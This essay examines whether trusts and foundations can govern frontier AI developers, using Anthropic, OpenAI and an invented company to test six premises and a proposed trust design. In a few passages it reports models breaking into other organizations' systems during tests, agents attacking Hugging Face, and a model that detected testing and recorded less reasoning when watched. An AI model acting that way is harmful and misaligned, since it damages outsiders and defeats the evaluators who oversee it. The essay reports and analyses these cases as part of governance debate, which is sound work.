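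#### The founders' power

The best argument for the founders' votes is that they prevent anyone else, such as an activist investor, from buying a majority of Anthropic and electing directors who would drop expensive safety work. The founders helped design the trust, and they may resist investors more energetically than a trustee who has another job. They have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

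The founders still have a large financial stake. Each held roughly 243 million Class A shares before the listing, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and a founder who gave away 80% of that would keep about $4 billion. Their belief in the mission also doesn't settle how they will act when it conflicts with their own plans. Glenn Davis, who heads the Council of Institutional Investors, a group that represents pension funds, said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". Davis was speaking for shareholders, but this lack of accountability is a problem for the public too. If the founders came to believe that beating a rival justified a dangerous release, the trust would need the seventh director to stop them.

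The trust leaves Anthropic's founders with less control than founders have at most companies with special founder shares. Mark Zuckerberg's votes can elect Meta's whole board, whereas the votes of Anthropic's founders elect three directors and the trust can fill three other seats with people who see the board's papers, question the managers and can vote against them. When the company filed for its listing, Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings was the lead independent director. Even a minority of directors can make ignoring a warning embarrassing for the founders, if the trust chooses people willing to give one.

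### Who can take the trustees to court

No attorney general routinely supervises the trust. Those named to enforce it are Anthropic and certain long-term shareholders, whom the trust may need to resist. If the trustees neglected the public in favor of profit, most of those with the right to sue would have gained from it, and the trustees could answer that shareholders' financial interests are part of their purpose.

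The listing made it easier to sue the directors, because a shareholder now needs only $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Such a suit would not cover the trustees who chose them. California could sue OpenAI's foundation over the attack on Hugging Face, and the foundation must notify the state in advance if it plans to give up its main rights. If Anthropic's trustees left a seat empty for a year or agreed to weaker rights, no public official would have a comparable right to be notified.

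## Whether such a body could govern a frontier AI developer

The argument for putting a frontier AI developer under a foundation or trust has six premises:

1. Some of the developer's decisions put outsiders at serious risk.
2. Directors who answer to investors will weigh that risk too lightly.
3. People with no financial stake will weigh it better.
4. They can learn enough, in time, to judge.
5. They can refuse or delay a decision and survive the reaction of staff and investors.
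6. One company's restraint reduces the total risk.

All six have to hold in the same case. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, the argument would work only about 26% of the time.

### 1. Some decisions put outsiders at serious risk

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The victims had no say in how the developers ran those tests. Google's incident happened in May, but the company disclosed it only in September, after a newspaper asked.

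This premise is the easiest to accept, because it requires only that some decisions be dangerous. In September, Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, AI agents pursuing aims their developers did not intend could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, partly by building lasting networks of hijacked computers (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). A skeptic can object that the known damage was small and that the worst predictions come from people who sell the technology. Amodei may be exaggerating, but even a tenth of the damage he describes would be a heavy loss for people who never agreed to the risk.

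### 2. Directors who answer to investors weigh the risk too lightly

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies their theory to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose 100 people own one Tarn share each. A bidder who plans to use Reece's cheaper reagent offers $1.2 million for each share, now worth $1 million. One owner would give up $300,000 to keep the tests accurate if the choice were hers alone. But she thinks her share has only a 5% chance of deciding the outcome, so accuracy counts for $15,000 in her decision, and she sells for a gain of $200,000. Directors who foresee this may adopt the cheaper reagent themselves, to keep the share price too high for the bidder.

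Nobody can buy Anthropic or OpenAI against the wishes of those who control them, so their directors don't face the threat of a hostile takeover. But competition still puts pressure on them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that each week a company holds back a model, rivals can win its customers, investors and researchers. She notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

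Disasters hurt investors too, but an investor can lose no more than the shares are worth. Suppose Harrow, an invented AI developer, is worth $50 billion. A new model would earn it $2 billion and give users another $1 billion in benefits, but might cause $500 billion in damage and bankrupt the company. Directors who count only shareholders' money will release the model unless the chance of disaster is above 4%, since 4% of $50 billion is $2 billion. Directors who count everyone's gains and losses will refuse to release it if the chance is above 0.6%. Liability law can't make the first group as cautious as the second, because Harrow has only $50 billion to pay with.

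Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, 2026, the day it announced that it was delaying its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is only weak evidence that investors value caution. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

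### 3. People with no financial stake weigh it better

Trustees who own no Harrow shares have no reason to ignore the other $450 billion of damage. But they also lose nothing by blocking a useful model, so they may be too cautious. Fried and Reiter object that OpenAI and Anthropic take billions from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up, which they see as a potentially unmanageable conflict.

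The Harrow example shows the possible consequences of each kind of mistake. In the last row, the trustees care about everyone but believe the danger is five times as great as it is.

| Who decides | Refuses if the chance of disaster is above | Expected cost of the worst mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who count only shareholders | 4% | Almost $17 billion, from releasing |
| Directors who count everyone | 0.6% | None |
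| Trustees who overestimate the risk fivefold | 0.12% | Almost $2.4 billion, from refusing |

On these figures, overcautious trustees do much less harm than directors who ignore the public. The result would change if the possible disaster were smaller or the model did more good, for example by speeding up the search for a cure. The argument for trustees is therefore strongest for rare decisions with very large possible harms, and weak for ordinary products.

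Owning no shares does not make trustees care about their duties. The politicians who ran Siena's banking foundation had no stake in its bank's profits and still served their own interests. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that Anthropic's trustees will come to think like the "virtual owners" of Danish companies, because they serve one-year terms and two had already left when the paper was written. A trustee who treats the post as a minor honor may approve whatever managers propose.

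Gadinis (2026), in a lecture on corporate law and AI, concluded that these legal structures give directors more freedom to choose safety but don't guarantee that they will. Companies may also drop the structures. In 2023 Elon Musk incorporated his AI company, xAI, in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Decoder reported that the status required a yearly outside assessment and a published report on xAI's effect on society. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on CNBC's reading of state records, xAI gave up the status in May 2024. Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission about two months earlier.

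Nobody outside xAI seems to have had the power to stop the change. At OpenAI, the foundation would have to consent to any change in the company's stated mission. This is a good reason to prefer a controlling body to PBC status alone, provided the body wants to keep the mission.

### 4. They can learn enough, in time, to judge

A part-time trustee depends on managers for information, and AI may give managers less reason to share it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a chief executive who tells directors about his plans partly because he wants their advice. If he can get advice privately from an AI system, he needs theirs less and tells them less. In the model, companies respond by appointing less independent boards. He tells these boards more, but they monitor him less, so he becomes harder to dismiss. Giving the directors AI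 as well recovers only some of the lost oversight. Nobody has yet shown that real boards behave this way, but executives at an AI developer are better placed than most to replace their directors' advice with AI.

Even a trustee with full access might not be able to judge whether a model is safe. In tests that Rodriguez describes, OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra after the testers said they could not tell whether it was safe, and a trustee with the same information could not have told either.

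A controlling body might not need to judge a model's safety itself. It can require managers to show that a model is safe enough, and wait if the evidence is inconclusive. Trustees would then have to recognize when evidence is missing, which is much easier than judging the model. But if tests keep getting less reliable, no new model will pass, and the trustees would have to lower the standard or stop the company's main business.

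Outside evaluators could help such a body. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in practice the companies are giving evaluators less access than that, partly to protect their intellectual property. A trust could hire its own evaluators and hear from them directly.

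Trustees also have less time to act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Trustees who meet every three months would have about twice as much change to catch up on at each meeting. After OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, warned that once AI becomes uncontrollable it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug", Board Agenda reported.

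### 5. They can refuse or delay a decision and survive the reaction

OpenAI's directors could not sustain their dismissal of Altman in 2023, even though investors had no votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes this to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold a claim on future profits and provide something the company can't do without. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell, but a researcher with shares can leave and take her skills with her, and a cloud provider with a stake can withhold computing power.

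OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from investors but paid staff in shares, so many of the employees who could cripple the company wanted what investors wanted. OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled, from $29 billion to about $80 billion, between two sales of employees' shares. Employees who earn only a salary would normally prefer a stable employer, but those who also hold shares have good reason to accept risk if the shares might triple again.

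The Harvard chapter considers two remedies:

- **Pay tied to safety.** Employees would receive more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals and avoided accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and some harms could take longer than three years to appear. The chapter suggests an outside referee, such as Anthropic's trust, to do the scoring.
- **Debt tied to the mission.** The company would borrow at low interest and pay staff and suppliers in cash. If it abandoned its mission, the debt would turn into shares and dilute everyone else's stake. But few lenders would accept a low return on a risky startup for the sake of a good cause.

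Employees sometimes favor slower development. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

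However, the signatories also wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Someone can want the whole industry to wait and still resent trustees who make only her company wait. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay himself, so nobody knows how his staff would react to one that trustees imposed over his objections.

Such a body could probably survive imposing a single delay, since a delay hurts staff much less than losing a popular leader or a planned share sale. It is much less certain that it could refuse to approve a very profitable model for a year.

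### 6. One company's restraint reduces the total risk

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei called this substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how far this and two other measures would postpone important milestones.

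| Measure | Estimated effect (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait of the same kind | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

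The first estimate works out at 8 to 12 hours gained for each week of delay. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low, but only a large error would change the conclusion. Anthropic delayed one training run and continued its other research, and its competitors did not stop. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that the wait stays in force throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

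If Harrow waits and a more reckless company takes the lead, the public may be worse off. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a two-player race modelled by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the other player sprints to catch up.

There are three replies, and all of them depend on what other companies or governments do next.

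Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for one company's responsible practices pushing its rivals to adopt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits that account. But accepting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and no rival is known to have postponed a model because Anthropic did. Amodei also concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

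A company can bargain with its rivals by offering to wait if they do. Managers could withdraw such an offer whenever it became inconvenient, but a trust with a veto could make it binding and confirm that the company was keeping its word. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original November date or when training starts. Agreements between competitors to slow down may also need an exemption from antitrust law, and one holdout could ruin them.

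A company that has already accepted a rule can show lawmakers that the rule is workable. If Anthropic's 14-day experiment helped persuade Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every developer, that would matter far more than the experiment's direct effect. Congress has passed no such law so far.

A controlling body can reduce the risk of accidents from its own company's carelessness without anyone else's cooperation. If OpenAI had contained its agents in July, they would not have attacked Hugging Face, whatever OpenAI's rivals were doing. But a controlling body acting alone can do very little about how soon dangerous AI arrives.

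### Why a few trustees should decide for everyone

The arrangement could be illegitimate even if all six premises are true. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but asks why the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and why Amodei in particular should set the pace when his company is winning. A trust only partly answers this objection, because Anthropic chose its first trustees, they chose their successors, and no voter can remove any of them.

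Defenders of trustees can reply that without them a chief executive would decide, and voters did not elect the chief executive either. They can add that a veto is a modest power, because delaying a model leaves the world roughly as it was, while releasing one may change it for people who never agreed to that.

The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because delay can also harm people who had no say. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a model would have sped up such a cure, patients could fairly question the right of seven strangers to hold the model back.

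Trustees would have a better claim to their power if outsiders appointed some of them, they published the reasons for their decisions, and a public authority could overrule them. Each of these changes would make them more like a regulator. They would still be deciding for people in countries that had no part in choosing them. Their authority is easiest to defend as a stopgap until governments act.

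### Public regulation and a state-held share

Many legal scholars would leave the main job to governments. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) accepts that good corporate governance can help during a transition, but argues that even the most creative version "cannot be a long-term substitute" for public control of catastrophic risks. He compares the task to controlling nuclear proliferation. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also stresses the lasting importance of outside regulation and the danger of letting corporations undermine it.

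In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that requiring companies to publish their safety practices was no longer enough. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November, he also wanted the government to be able to block the training and internal use of a dangerous model.

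A state could also hold a golden share in each developer, a special class of share that carries a veto over specified decisions. It would work like the share that protects Reuters, except that a government would hold it.

| | Trust or foundation | Regulator | State-held special share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One company | Every company within its jurisdiction | One company per share |
| Authority comes from | The founders | A law | A law or a deal with the company |
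| Could see | Anything its terms entitle it to | What the law requires companies to disclose | Anything its terms entitle it to |
| Main danger | Capture by managers or founders | Capture by the industry, or too few experts | Use for the government's own ends |

A regulator has a decisive advantage over a trust because it can make Harrow's rivals wait too. But laws take years to pass, and governments may not want them. Within days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". A state-held share would be quicker to create, and elected officials would have a stronger claim to that power than trustees do. But they might use it to speed up a model that the military wanted, or to punish a company that criticized them. A minister who held shares in some developers but not others would also have trouble regulating them all fairly.

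A trust and a regulator work better together. The regulator could rely on the trust's staff to notice problems that an annual inspection would miss, and the trust could defend a delay more easily if the law imposed the same delay on every developer. The trust could also stop its company from lobbying against safety laws, which no regulator could easily do. The danger is that managers will cite the trust as proof that no law is necessary. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* rejects that inference, arguing that citizens who believe AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

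### A stronger design in three hard cases

Suppose Harrow's founders take all this seriously and set up a trust with five features:

- **Outside appointment.** The trust has seven members with single six-year terms. A national academy of sciences, a federation of consumer groups and an association of hospitals appoint one each. The other four choose their own successors, and no politician or Harrow employee may serve.
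- **Its own technical staff.** Twenty people on the trust's payroll can examine any model that Harrow is developing.
- **A release veto.** The trust can block a release for 90 days at a time if it publishes its reasons. Putting a model to work on Harrow's own research counts as a release.
- **Protected funding.** The founders give the trust $750 million. At a 4% return, this provides $30 million a year, which Harrow cannot cut.
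- **A public enforcer.** The state's attorney general receives a record of every decision, can sue the members, and must consent before anyone weakens the trust's powers.

This corrects several weaknesses of the existing structures. OpenAI's safety committee can stop releases but has no known staff of its own, and Anthropic's trust has no veto.

#### A profitable but risky release

Harrow wants to release the $2 billion model described earlier. Because the model can often tell when someone is testing it, the trust's staff can say only that the chance of disaster is between 0.2% and 3%. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 1.6%. The expected damage is then $8 billion, compared with benefits of $3 billion, so the trust refuses to allow the release for 90 days.

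The design should pass this test. The members own no shares, they did not have to rely on Harrow's summary, and the attorney general would see if they ignored their own staff. But if the tests are no better by day 91, the trust will have to refuse again on the same evidence. The trust can block Harrow's managers, but it can't stop a rival from releasing an equally capable model on day 40. Criminals could then use that model, and holding back Harrow's would prevent much less harm.

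#### A staff revolt

Harrow's chief executive tells its 800 employees that the trust has lost the company its lead. Six hundred sign a letter threatening to join a rival. A typical signatory holds $2 million in shares and would forfeit half of them by leaving. If the delay lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $100,000 on paper by staying and $1 million by leaving. Most people would stay, unless the rival compensated them for the forfeited shares. Doing that for all 600 would cost $600 million, which a large technology company could afford.

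Harrow's trust is in a stronger position than OpenAI's board was in 2023. It has published its reasons, its staff can explain the evidence to Harrow's researchers, and the chief executive still has his job. But none of the five features changes who holds the shares. The trust would probably survive one delay but might not survive a third. Safety-linked pay would help, as would a law that made the rival wait too, because employees would then gain much less by moving.

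#### An urgent need for capital

Harrow now has four months of cash and needs $10 billion. The only willing investor demands that the trust give up its veto. The trust's own $750 million in protected funding keeps it independent, but that is less than a tenth of what Harrow needs and would not save the company.

The attorney general's right of consent helps at first. An investor who knows that the trustees can't sign away the veto on their own may settle for a lower share price instead. But the investor may also decline to invest, in which case Harrow goes bankrupt and sells its models to the highest bidder, possibly a company with no trust.

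Suppose the trustees rate the danger to the public at 1 if they keep the veto and Harrow survives, 3 if they give up the veto, and 5 if the models go to that bidder. If the chance that the investor walks away is *q*, keeping the veto has an expected danger of 1 + 4*q*, which is less than 3 only if *q* is below 50%. Trustees who care only about safety may therefore have a good reason to give up their main power, and an attorney general who wants to save local jobs may well agree.

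The design handles this case worst. A sixth feature, requiring Harrow always to keep a year's cash in reserve, would make the crisis less likely but slow the company's growth. Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will accept a mission-bound structure when a company is doing well and they are competing to buy in. Harrow's founders would have to settle the trust's powers during such a period, because trustees have little bargaining power when they are short of both cash and bidders.
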